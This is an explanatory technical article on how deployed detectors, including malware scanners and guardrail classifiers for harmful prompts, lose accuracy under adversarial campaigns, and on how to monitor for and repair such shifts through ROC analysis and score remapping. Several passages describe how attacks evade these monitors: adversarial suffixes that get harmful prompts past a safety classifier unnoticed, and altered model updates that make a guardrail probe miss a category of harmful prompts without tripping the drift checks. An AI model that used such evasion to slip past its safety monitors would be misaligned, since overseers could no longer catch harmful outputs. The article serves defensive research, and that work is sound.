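# Correcting a deployed classifier's outputs when an adversary shifts its inputs

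## Scores, thresholds and the shifts an adversary can cause

A malware detector is a classifier, a program that assigns each file to one of two classes, malicious or benign. Developers commonly build these detectors with machine learning. They run a neural network on many files whose class they already know and adjust its weights, the network's internal numbers, until its outputs match the known classes. Detectors of AI-generated images, network intrusions and harmful chatbot prompts work the same way. The positive class is whatever the detector is meant to catch, and everything it should let through is benign.

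The method assumes that future files will resemble the training files, but malware authors have an incentive to break that assumption. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists the main sources of change as added functions, adaptation to new environments and obfuscation, which means rewriting code to disguise what it does. According to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it. A detector trained only once therefore becomes less accurate over time. The usual remedy, according to *Trident*, is to have experts label new samples, add them to the training set and retrain the detector.

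A remedy that takes less work is to leave the trained network alone and change only the last step, which turns the network's output into a decision. Whether this can work depends on what the adversary has changed.

### From score to decision

A detector's network can give each file a single score, s, that is higher for files more likely to be malicious. The score here is the logit, the value the network computes before a final sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 4.6 becomes 0.99. The detector flags a file when its score reaches a chosen threshold.

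The class-conditional score distributions, p(s|0) and p(s|1), describe the scores of benign and malicious files respectively. As an invented example, suppose that benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, and that malicious scores have the same distribution but with a mean of +8. The distributions overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. The true-positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Raising the threshold from 0 to 4.6 reduces the true-positive rate from 97.7% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 0.08%.

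Each such pair of rates is an operating point. Sweeping the threshold across the full range of scores traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) shows that the area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC in the example is 0.998. If a detector's two score distributions were identical, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

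Nothing so far depends on the prior, π, which is the share of incoming files that are malicious. Sameni points out that a change in the prior leaves the shape of the ROC curve the same but changes precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If one file in a hundred is malicious, 30% of the example detector's alarms are correct at threshold 0 and 91% at threshold 4.6.

Choosing the threshold well requires the likelihood ratio, p(s|1)/p(s|0), which measures how many times more often a given score occurs among malicious files than among benign ones. Let a false alarm cost c_FP and a missed infection cost c_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging is the cheaper choice at score s whenever π · p(s|1) · c_FN exceeds (1 − π) · p(s|0) · c_FP. Rearranged, this gives the Bayes rule:

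flag when p(s|1)/p(s|0) > [(1 − π)/π] · [c_FP/c_FN]

The right-hand side is a constant set by the prior and the costs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives a slightly more general form of the rule that also includes costs or rewards for correct decisions. Written with s, the rule is the best among those that use only the score. Replacing s with the whole file x gives the best rule of all, which does at least as well as the score-only version.

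In the example, the likelihood ratio equals e^s, so the rule is a threshold on the score. With a prior of 1% and equal costs, the constant is 99, and the detector should flag files that score above ln 99, about 4.6. If a missed infection costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the constant falls to 9.9 and the threshold to 2.3. In practice, a single threshold suffices as long as the likelihood ratio rises with the score, even if it doesn't equal e^s, because, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes, any increasing function of the ratio yields the same decisions. If the ratio rises and then falls, no single threshold on the score reproduces the Bayes rule.

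The last term is calibration, which means that a detector's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among files to which a calibrated detector gives 0.7, about 70% should turn out malicious. Calibration holds for a particular population. The example detector's sigmoid outputs are calibrated for traffic that is half malicious, so at a prior of 1% a file with a score of 4.6 still gets an output of 0.99, although the true probability is one half. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, describes the standard fix, which is to learn a map on held-out data that converts a trained model's outputs into better probabilities. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) claims that adding such a stage at the end of the pipeline can fix any miscalibrated system. That claim is only about the probabilities, and the map still gives the same probability to any two files with the same score, however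 different the files are.

### What an adversary can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between training and deployment. It sorts the cases by what stays fixed.

A change in the prior alters the share of positives but leaves the class-conditional distributions fixed. Criminals cause this shift if they send twenty-five times as many copies of all the existing malware, in the same mix as before. Each file's score depends only on the file, so the score distributions p(s|0) and p(s|1) also stay fixed. If the surge raises the prior in the example from 1% to 20%, the constant in the Bayes rule drops from 99 to 4 and the best threshold drops from 4.6 to 1.4. The new threshold catches 95% of the malware with a false-positive rate just under 1%.

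Covariate shift changes how often each input appears but not the probability of the label given the input. Suppose 30% of installers for pirated software are malicious. An attacker who buys search advertising for download sites might raise such installers from 1% of incoming files to 10% without changing the share that is malicious. Each file is as likely to be malicious as before, so the Bayes rule on the whole input does not change.

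A decision rule that uses only the score can stop being optimal when the mix of files changes, even if the probability of malice given the full input does not. Suppose these installers and a certain kind of administrative script both score 1, and 30% of the installers and 80% of the scripts are malicious. With equal numbers of each, 55% of the files at that score are malicious; with nine installers to every script, 35% are, and the best decision at that score is reversed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines more generally whether covariate shift still holds when some of the information about each input is discarded. If it still holds for the score, the probability of malice at each score stays the same, so a rule that was optimal for the score remains optimal and no correction of the output can improve on it.

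Evasion changes the class-conditional distributions themselves. An attacker appends bytes to a malicious file, or rewrites it, until its score drops, without reducing the damage it does. Suppose that half the malware in the example now scores close to −6, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At the threshold of 4.6, the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 40% but the false-positive rate stays the same, so an operator who watches only false alarms notices nothing. The evidence that a score provides also changes. Before the attack, the likelihood ratio at −6 was about 1 to 400, strong evidence that a file was benign. It is now about 2.3 to 1 in favour of malice, while at −2, a higher score, it is only about 1 to 14.

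Image detectors undergo a similar change whenever a new image generator appears. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, found that a detector trained on fakes from one generator tended to score fakes from unfamiliar generators as real. They assume that the distribution of real photographs stays roughly the same. An adversary who wants to discredit a detector can break that kind of assumption by altering benign files until they set off alarms.

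The names for this last kind of shift are inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it concept shift when the class causes the features and the prior stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves that term for a change in the probability of the label given the input while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. In the malware literature, "concept drift" covers nearly any kind of shift; *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines it as any change over time in the statistical properties of data. The term "changed class-conditionals" is clumsier but unambiguous.

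Real attacks also combine different kinds of shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which the prior and the class-conditionals change together, because they considered such shifts rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their claim of rarity fits poorly with their own observation that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift. An attacker who has found a way past a detector will probably send more malware as well as different malware. Yang and colleagues treat simultaneous shifts as the normal case for image detectors.

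An operator cannot always tell from the traffic which shift is under way. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the definitions can overlap. If the features separated malware from benign files perfectly, a surge of malware would count as both a changed prior and covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. Unlabelled files show only how often each input occurs, and covariate shift allows those frequencies to change in any way, including the way a surge of malware would change them. A changed prior calls for a new threshold, but covariate shift leaves the best rule on the whole input unchanged. To tell which applies, the operator needs labels or outside knowledge of what the attackers are doing.

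### Output corrections and why they need a campaign

An output correction is a function of the score alone, applied after the frozen network and before the decision. A threshold shift adds a constant to every score, which keeps the files in the same order and is equivalent to moving the threshold. Score remapping replaces each score with a new estimate of the probability that the file is malicious, which need not rise with the score. Remapping can reverse the detector's original decision for scores within some interval, which is called a decision reversal.

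Correcting the outputs is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Retraining takes many expert labels, the original training data, computing time and a new round of testing, and a company that licenses its detector from a vendor may have none of these. Yang and colleagues stress that their correction, a single added constant, requires no access to training data or to the model's internals. A function of one variable fits in a small table. Once an operator has recent data to fit it on, they can send that table to thousands of machines within hours and withdraw it just as easily when the attack ends.

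An output correction works only from the network's score, so it cannot recover information the network discarded. If an evasive file and an ordinary spreadsheet program both score −6, every output correction treats them alike, even when the evasive file contains a block of padding that an analyst would spot at once. Retraining could teach the network to use the padding.

A correction also has to be fitted to a change in the score distributions, so it can't be fitted to a single adversarial input. One evasive file among a day's 100,000 leaves both distributions almost unchanged. In the example's ordinary traffic, with a prior of 1%, about one file in 40,000 at a score of −6 is malicious, so reversing the decision there to catch one attacker would cause a false alarm for nearly every file at that score. A campaign is a sustained stream of adversarial inputs large enough to change the distributions.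 If half the malware moves to around −6, one file in 45 at that score is malicious. If the attack also raises the prior to 40%, six in ten are malicious, and reversing the decision is right. An operator can also measure the detection rate during a campaign. If the detector caught 40 of 100 recent files labelled malicious, the operator can place the true rate between roughly 30% and 50%, whereas a single file would give an estimate of either 0% or 100%.

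*Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) makes the case for defending against campaigns in this way. Seven researchers at the security company Symantec wrote it for engineers in prognostics and health management, who monitor machinery for signs of wear. That field's society also published the work as *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*. The researchers thought that work on adversarial inputs had focused on the wrong target, the single "statistically invisible" input. They set out to show how a campaign deforms the ROC curve and when a new layer on the output can repair it, and they tried this layer on handwritten digits and malware. They also make a stronger claim, that no amount of hardening at training time can protect a model against every future one-off attack without reducing accuracy in ordinary traffic.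 This claim rests mainly on a one-dimensional mathematical model, and they write only that their investigation "suggests" it. The proposed layer needs estimates of which recent files were malicious. Echauz and colleagues say these could take from under a second, for a device connected to a cloud reputation service, to days, for one that is offline.

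## Detecting that the scores have shifted

An operator has to detect a shift before correcting for it, and also detect when it ends, because a correction fitted to an attack causes errors on ordinary traffic. Changes in the scores are easy to record but harder to connect to errors, because identifying an error requires the true label, which may arrive late or not at all. What an operator can learn therefore depends on whether they have recent labelled inputs, a stored set of inputs known to be benign, or only unlabelled traffic.

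### Delayed labels

With labels for recent inputs, the operator can estimate every quantity needed for a correction: the prior, both class-conditional score distributions, and the true-positive and false-positive rates at the current threshold. Echauz and colleagues propose keeping a histogram of recent scores for each class and smoothing it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve at every observed score and adds the curves up. They would declare a campaign when the error rates become abnormally high or the measured ROC curve changes shape, and would use the same measurements to decide when to restore the original detector.

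If only 1% of files are malicious, an operator must label about 10,000 randomly chosen files to find 100 malicious ones. Labelling only the files that the detector flagged takes less work, but that sample contains no missed malware and so cannot show a fall in the detection rate. Even with a random sample, the operator cannot detect a new campaign until its files have been labelled, and will not count an evasive file as an error if the labelling service also misclassifies it.

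A test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives about eighteen false alarms a year if it is run every day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead treats monitoring as one continuing test and limits that test's probability of a false alarm. The test raises an alarm when the model's running average loss exceeds its loss under normal conditions by too much.

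A single measure of loss can hide which kind of error has increased. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, missed many more attacks when the text was about code, but still flagged little benign text. A simpler detector based on word frequencies still caught attacks in text about code, but flagged more benign legal text. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, hid both failures, so an operator should track the rates of missed attacks and false alarms separately.

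### Why AUC is the wrong alarm

AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can stay high while a detector with a fixed threshold fails. If every malicious score in the example malware detector drops by 4, the AUC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983, but the true-positive rate at the threshold of 4.6 falls from 80% to 44%. If every score in both classes rises by 4, the AUC does not change, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.08% to 1.6%.

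Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on guardrail probes, which are small linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then froze the probe and the threshold and replaced the model with an updated version. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them with a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

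The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from an update that trained the base version of Mistral-7B to follow instructions. That update lowered the AUC by 0.0058. The AUC changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cases, although the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them. In another case the scores moved the other way, and the true-positive rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while the AUC stayed almost the same. Shire and Kim also tried an alarm that fires when the AUC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and network layer, it caught 1.9% of those in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

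The prompts were the same before and after, so model updates caused these shifts, not adversarial inputs. The measurements therefore show that an operating point can move a long way while the ranking holds, but they don't show how often attackers cause such a shift. Evasion can also damage the ranking. When half the malware in the example moves to around −6, the AUC falls to about 0.84, which would trigger an AUC alarm. But anyone with the labels to compute AUC can also measure the two error rates at the current threshold, which are what the detector's users experience.

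### A stored benign set

An operator can keep the benign inputs used to set the threshold, score them again after an update to the network, and count how many reach the threshold. This requires no new labels. The count is noisy because, at a target false positive rate of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 stored inputs reach the threshold.

Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses all the stored scores. It takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ before and after the update, treats both sets as normally distributed, and compares the tails above the threshold T:

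G = [1 − Φ((T − μ_after)/σ_after)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_before)/σ_before)]

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the numerator and denominator each estimate a false-positive rate. The check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled (G ≥ 2) or fallen by at least half (G ≤ 0.5). In the example detector, an update that raised the mean benign score from −8 to −6 would give G ≈ 4.9 at the threshold of 4.6.

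On the 156 combinations, the check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.8% of the undamaged ones (its specificity). Counting the stored prompts above the threshold gave a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 88.6%. Shire and Kim also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to the same scores. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, so it responds to a difference anywhere in the scores. The test had a sensitivity of 96.6% but a specificity of only 54.3%, so it flagged almost half the undamaged cases. Most benign scores lie well below the threshold and can move without changing any decision.

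These figures have no confidence intervals, and Shire and Kim chose the factor-of-two cut-offs after seeing their first scores. The small difference between estimating the rate and counting it is therefore weak evidence that either method is better. The gap in specificity between the KS test and those two methods is much larger.

Re-scoring a stored set of files detects only changes in the network. If the network stays frozen while attackers change their files, the stored files get the same scores as before. Re-scoring still helps the operator rule out a faulty update as the cause when live scores change. To detect a change in benign traffic, such as a new office program that scores high, the operator needs recent inputs that someone has confirmed to be benign. Both sets must be trustworthy, because anyone who can add inputs to either one can distort the check and any threshold re-set from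 it.

A defender cannot detect evasion from benign inputs, even recent ones. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) tested two network intrusion detectors, which classify records of network connections (flows) as benign or as attacks. They moved the features of 15,000 attack flows part of the way towards the average benign flow and left 15,000 benign flows unchanged. One detector used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its false-positive rate was 0.57% at every attack strength, but its true-positive rate fell from 99.89% to 45.09% when the attack flows had moved a fifth of the way.

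The false-positive rate stayed constant because the benign flows did not change, as is the case whenever attackers alter only their own traffic. Atif and Ali acknowledge that some altered flows may be impossible to produce on a real network, which limits what the experiment can show about how much detection falls.

The operator might notice fewer alarms. If 1% of flows were attacks, evasion would reduce the XGBoost detector's alarms from 1.56% of all flows to 1.02%. But the same fall would occur without evasion if attacks dropped to 0.45% of flows.

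Stored malicious inputs can fill part of this gap when the network has changed. Shire and Kim altered model updates to make the probe miss a chosen category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without triggering either the AUC alarm or the estimated-rate check. Re-scoring a separate set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the drop in detection, but they designed that test after seeing the attack's results.

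### Unlabelled traffic only

Without labels, the operator sees only the combined distribution of scores, π · p(s|1) + (1 − π) · p(s|0). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, states that lost performance cannot be measured from such data without further assumptions. More scores near −6 could mean that malware now scores in that range or that an office has installed more spreadsheet programs. An alarm on unlabelled traffic is therefore best treated as a reason to obtain labels.

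In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) built such an alarm for classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The monitor keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores and computes the KS statistic between the window and a frozen reference sample. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest statistic in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules).

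The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs across four classifiers and five kinds of shift. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the alarm came on average 39.7 prompts after the start of the shift. Every shifted stream set off an alarm at some point, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

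Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts benign, so the experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The monitor would have gone off even if the classifier had made no errors and given every harmful prompt a high score. The streams also switched abruptly from no shifted prompts to only shifted prompts, whereas in a real campaign the adversary's prompts are mixed with ordinary traffic.

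Smaller campaigns are much harder to detect. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, Leong's KS monitor raised an alarm in at least 80% of runs only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, did so at 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its reliability is uncertain because its false-alarm rate on mixed benign traffic was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, a conflict that Leong did not resolve. In the malware detector example, if malware is 1% of traffic and half of it moves to scores around −6, the cumulative distribution of all scores changes by at most half a percentage point. Chance alone typically produces a much larger difference, about eight points, between a window of 100 scores and the distribution it came from.

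Attacks that succeed are also hard to detect because their scores resemble benign ones. Leong took 22 prompts that had fooled a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa. Each had an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to lower the score. When Leong streamed the prompts through the same classifier, the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, and four of the prompts lost their suffixes because the test software cut off long texts. The result therefore shows that the problem can occur, but is only a rough guide to how often it does.

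Echauz and colleagues describe an alarm simple enough to run on a device that receives no labels. The device counts the scores in a band around the threshold and raises the alarm when their share is well above its historical level. The alarm relies on attackers making small changes that push an input only just across the threshold. This is plausible for images, where a person might notice a large change. In their test on handwritten digits, the adversarial scores clustered around the threshold.

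Suppose the example malware detector receives 100,000 files a day, 1% of them malicious, and counts the scores within 1 of its threshold of 4.6. On an ordinary day the count is about 290. If the scores of half the malware move to just below the threshold, the count rises to about 720. If they move to around −6 instead, the count falls to about 220 and the alarm does not go off.

Malware authors can aim for such confident errors because an altered file must keep working but need not look like the original. In their malware test, Echauz and colleagues appended bytes to files until the detector misjudged them with a stated confidence above 0.97. None of the resulting scores fell between −4 and 4, and the detector's threshold was 2.2. The researchers concluded that counting scores near the threshold would not work against this campaign.

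### Telling benign from adversarial shift

Traffic changes for many harmless reasons, and operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that fires each time. When Leong replaced uniform benign traffic with a mixture that included code, conversations and creative writing, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%, but this works only for kinds of traffic that the operator has already seen.

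More elaborate detectors have the same weakness. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined four datasets, including bank-marketing and credit-default records, where a shift lowered accuracy by less than the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points. Five standard shift detectors still separated the old data from the new with an AUC of at least 0.9. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found a similar fault in JailDAM, a detector that learns to reconstruct benign inputs and treats any input it reconstructs badly as an attack. Harmless questions about medical images, which were absent from JailDAM's training data, scored almost the same as malicious inputs.

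Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, looked for traces more specific to attacks. Small adversarial changes tend to leave images close to a decision boundary, so their test measures how widely the network's internal features spread in a batch of images and how they respond to random noise, rather than using the network's final score. On standard image datasets, it detected adversarial images more reliably than earlier tests of this kind, even in batches of ten. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a benign shift with the same effect on the features could also trigger it. Their reasoning about decision boundaries also may not hold for malware that an attacker has pushed far past the threshold.

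According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), adversarial drift changes only the malicious class, depends on the deployed classifier and is intended to make it fail. An operator with labels can check whether only the scores of malicious inputs have moved, but this is suggestive evidence at best. A new malware family written without regard to the detector would produce the same pattern, and an attacker can also alter benign files to cause false alarms, as Echauz and colleagues did with 512 files.

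A score shift specific to the deployed classifier is a more useful clue, and an operator can look for one without labels by running a second classifier alongside it. Leong collected 49 prompts with optimised suffixes that DeBERTa scored as safe and compared its scores with those of Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted. The two classifiers disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37 of the 49 prompts, but on only six when the suffixes were random and of the same length. For pairs of classifiers that did not include DeBERTa, Leong found no significant difference between optimised and random suffixes. The signal therefore responds to attacks on a particular classifier and not merely to strange text, but it misses inputs that fool both classifiers.

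*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses disagreement between models to avoid false alarms about harmless shifts, and proves that its method detects harmful ones under certain assumptions. When labels are available, *WATCH* (2025) can narrow down the type of shift by running one test on the inputs alone and another on inputs and labels together. If both tests raise an alarm, this indicates an extreme covariate shift. If only the test with labels does, this indicates a change in the probability of the label given the input. Knowing the type of shift helps in choosing a correction, but it doesn't show whether an attacker caused the shift, because an attacker can cause either type.

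| Signal | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive and false-positive rates at the current threshold | Recent labels for a random sample of traffic | Campaigns too new to have labels; attacks that also fool the labellers |
| AUC | Recent labels for both classes | Shifts that move scores across the threshold but largely preserve their ranking |
| False-positive rate on stored benign inputs, counted or estimated | The stored inputs and the updated network | Every change in incoming traffic; lost detection of malicious inputs |
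| False-positive rate on recent benign inputs | Recent inputs confirmed as benign | Evasion that changes only malicious inputs |
| KS statistic on live scores | Unlabelled scores and a representative reference sample | Small campaigns; attacks that score like benign inputs; whether a change is harmful |
| Share of scores near the threshold | Unlabelled scores and their historical share | Campaigns of confidently misjudged inputs |
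| Disagreement with another classifier | Both classifiers' scores on the same inputs | Attacks that fool both classifiers |

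## Using the ROC curve to choose a correction

When recent labels confirm that a detector's error rates have changed, the operator can replot the ROC curve and compare it with the old one. If the curve has kept its shape, a new threshold is enough. If the shape has changed, how it changed shows how much any output correction could recover.

### Slope and the best operating point

Lowering the threshold slightly from s flags more malicious inputs, in proportion to p(s|1), and more benign ones, in proportion to p(s|0). The ROC curve rises by the first amount and moves right by the second, so its slope at that point is the likelihood ratio p(s|1)/p(s|0). For the example malware detector, whose ratio is e^s, the slope is 99 at the threshold of 4.6 and 1 at the threshold of 0.

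In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett use the slope to find the operating point with the lowest expected cost. Two points have the same expected cost if the line joining them has a slope of [(1 − π)/π] · [c_FP/c_FN], the constant in the Bayes rule. Higher lines with this slope have lower expected cost, so the best operating point is where the highest line that reaches the curve touches it. With a prior of 1% and equal costs, the slope is 99, and the line touches the curve near its steep left end.

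Using the ROC curve to choose a correction is simplest when the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proves that, for continuous score distributions, the curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. This is also the condition for a single threshold to be enough, whatever the prior and the costs.

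Applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves the ROC curve unchanged, a standard property listed in *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023). So when every score rises by 4, as in the earlier example, the operating point moves along the same curve, and raising the threshold by 4 moves it back. But if an adversary has changed the curve's shape, a correction that keeps the scores in strict order cannot repair it.

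### A one-dimensional campaign

Echauz and colleagues study such damage in a model where each input is a single number that also serves as its score. Scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10. An input is malicious if its score plus random noise is positive. The noise follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and centred on 0, so an input with score s is malicious with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Half of all inputs are malicious, the likelihood ratio is e^s, and the best threshold is 0 when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

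Even this ideal detector makes errors. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that score above 0:

(1/10) ∫₀¹⁰ 1/(1 + e^s) ds ≈ (ln 2)/10 ≈ 0.0693

The detector flags 6.93% of benign inputs and, by symmetry, misses 6.93% of malicious ones, so its operating point is (0.069, 0.931) and its accuracy is 0.93. Most of its errors are on inputs that score near the threshold. It misclassifies about half of the inputs that score 0, but only about one in 150 of those that score 5.

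Echauz and colleagues call inputs that the detector classifies correctly "clear" and those it misclassifies "turbid". In their campaign, the turbid share of each class rises from 6.93% to 50%. To cause this, attackers must both disguise malware so that it scores below 0 and alter benign inputs so that they score above 0. The scores within each group keep their usual spread, so the turbid inputs still cluster around the threshold.

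The new likelihood ratio follows from counting how much each group has grown or shrunk. The turbid share has grown by a factor of 0.5/0.0693, or 7.21, and the clear share has shrunk by a factor of 0.5/0.9307, or 0.537. Above 0, malicious inputs are clear and benign ones turbid, so the ratio e^s is multiplied by 0.537/7.21, which is the same as dividing it by 13.43. Below 0 the roles are exchanged and the ratio is multiplied by 13.43. Taking logarithms gives:

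ln[p(s|1)/p(s|0)] = s − 2.597 for s above 0

ln[p(s|1)/p(s|0)] = s + 2.597 for s below 0

Here 2.597 is ln(0.9307/0.0693). Because the classes are equally common, these are also the log-odds that an input is malicious. (The formula that Echauz and colleagues print for the two campaign distributions has the classes swapped, but their definitions of clear and turbid lead to the log-odds above.)

Near the threshold, the original decisions are now wrong more often than not. The probability that an input scoring 1 is malicious has fallen from 0.73 before the campaign to 0.17 during it. For an input scoring −1, the probability has risen from 0.27 to 0.83. Beyond 2.597 in either direction, the original decisions are still right more often than not. The best rule therefore flags inputs that score above 2.597 or between −2.597 and 0, and passes the rest. The table compares this rule with rules that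 use a single threshold.

| Rule during the campaign | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged threshold of 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Threshold raised to 2.597 | 0.052 | 0.394 | 0.67 |
| Threshold lowered to −2.597 | 0.606 | 0.948 | 0.67 |
| Decisions reversed between −2.597 and 2.597 | 0.158 | 0.842 | 0.84 |

The unchanged detector performs no better than chance. Moving the threshold in either direction helps by correcting the decisions on one side of 0, but those on the other side remain wrong. Reversal corrects both sides and recovers about four fifths of the lost accuracy. No output correction can recover the rest, because clear and turbid inputs share the same scores.

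The damage appears on the ROC curve as a dent at the old operating point. Echauz and colleagues call this dent a "pinch-down". From left to right, the curve's slope falls to 1 at (0.052, 0.394) and to 0.07 just before (0.5, 0.5). It jumps to 13.4 there and falls again, reaching 1 at (0.606, 0.948). The curve looks like two arches that meet at (0.5, 0.5), and Echauz and colleagues compare it to a seagull.

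The position of the dent shows what the attackers have done, because its coordinates are the error rates at the old threshold. Disguised malware moves it down, and altered benign inputs move it to the right. Echauz and colleagues note that attackers who could remove inputs as well as add them could put it anywhere on the plot. To move it to the bottom right corner, however, they would need to know the true class of every input and be able to make the detector misclassify each one.

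### Repairing a dent

The convex hull of an ROC curve is the smallest convex region that contains it, and its upper edge spans each dent with a straight line. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends. Scott, Niranjan and Prager obtain the same result in *Realisable Classifiers* by randomly combining two existing classifiers. In the model, the line runs from (0.052, 0.394) to (0.606, 0.948) with a slope of 1, so with equal priors and costs every point on it has the same accuracy, 0.67, and choosing at random is no more accurate than using either threshold alone.

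Recalibration reaches the same line if its output never falls as the score rises. Gneiting and Vogel describe the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which turns a measured curve into its hull by merging neighbouring scores whenever the estimated probability of malice would otherwise fall. In the model, it would merge all scores between −2.597 and 2.597 and give each a probability of one half. That range contains 55% of the campaign's inputs, and the reversal rule classifies 81% of those correctly.

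To see how reversal gets above the hull, consider what it flags. It flags everything above 2.597, which gives the first end of the line. It also flags the inputs between −2.597 and 0, which are those flagged at the threshold of −2.597 minus those flagged at 0. Its operating point is therefore the sum of the two ends minus the bottom of the dent:

(0.052 + 0.606 − 0.5, 0.394 + 0.948 − 0.5) = (0.158, 0.842)

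The repaired point is the bottom of the dent reflected through (0.329, 0.671), the midpoint of the line. The further the dent lies below the hull, the further the repaired point lies above it.

Flach and Wu (2005) had already proposed this kind of repair in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*. ("Concavities" here are dents in the curve; machine-learning researchers often call a curve without dents convex, although mathematicians call it concave.) When an operating point lies below the line joining two others, they combine the two better models with an inversion of the poorer one. For a classifier that ranks inputs by score, this means treating certain score intervals as unreliable and candidates for inversion. They tested the method on 23 public datasets. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and two validation sets, it significantly improved results on more than half of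 the datasets and significantly worsened them on one.

Reflecting one point does not guarantee the best curve everywhere. In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007) describe Flach and Wu's method as a local, greedy search that often leaves new dents in the curve. They instead rank the possible outputs by likelihood ratio and flag them from the highest down. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same outputs has a higher true-positive rate at any given false-positive rate.

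They illustrate the difference with two binary classifiers, whose combined output has four possible values. One original operating point, (0.499, 0.6), lies in a dent, and Flach and Wu's repair moves it to (0.1, 0.9). This leaves a neighbouring point, (0.099, 0.6), in a new dent. Ranking by likelihood ratio replaces that neighbour with (0.001, 0.3) and removes the new dent. Similarly, in the one-dimensional campaign, inverting the order of all the scores between −2.597 and 2.597 gives a curve that passes through the best point, (0.158, 0.842), but has a dent on either side of it. Ranking by the new log-odds removes both dents and raises the AUC during the campaign from 0.70 for the raw scores to about 0.92, compared with 0.98 before the campaign.

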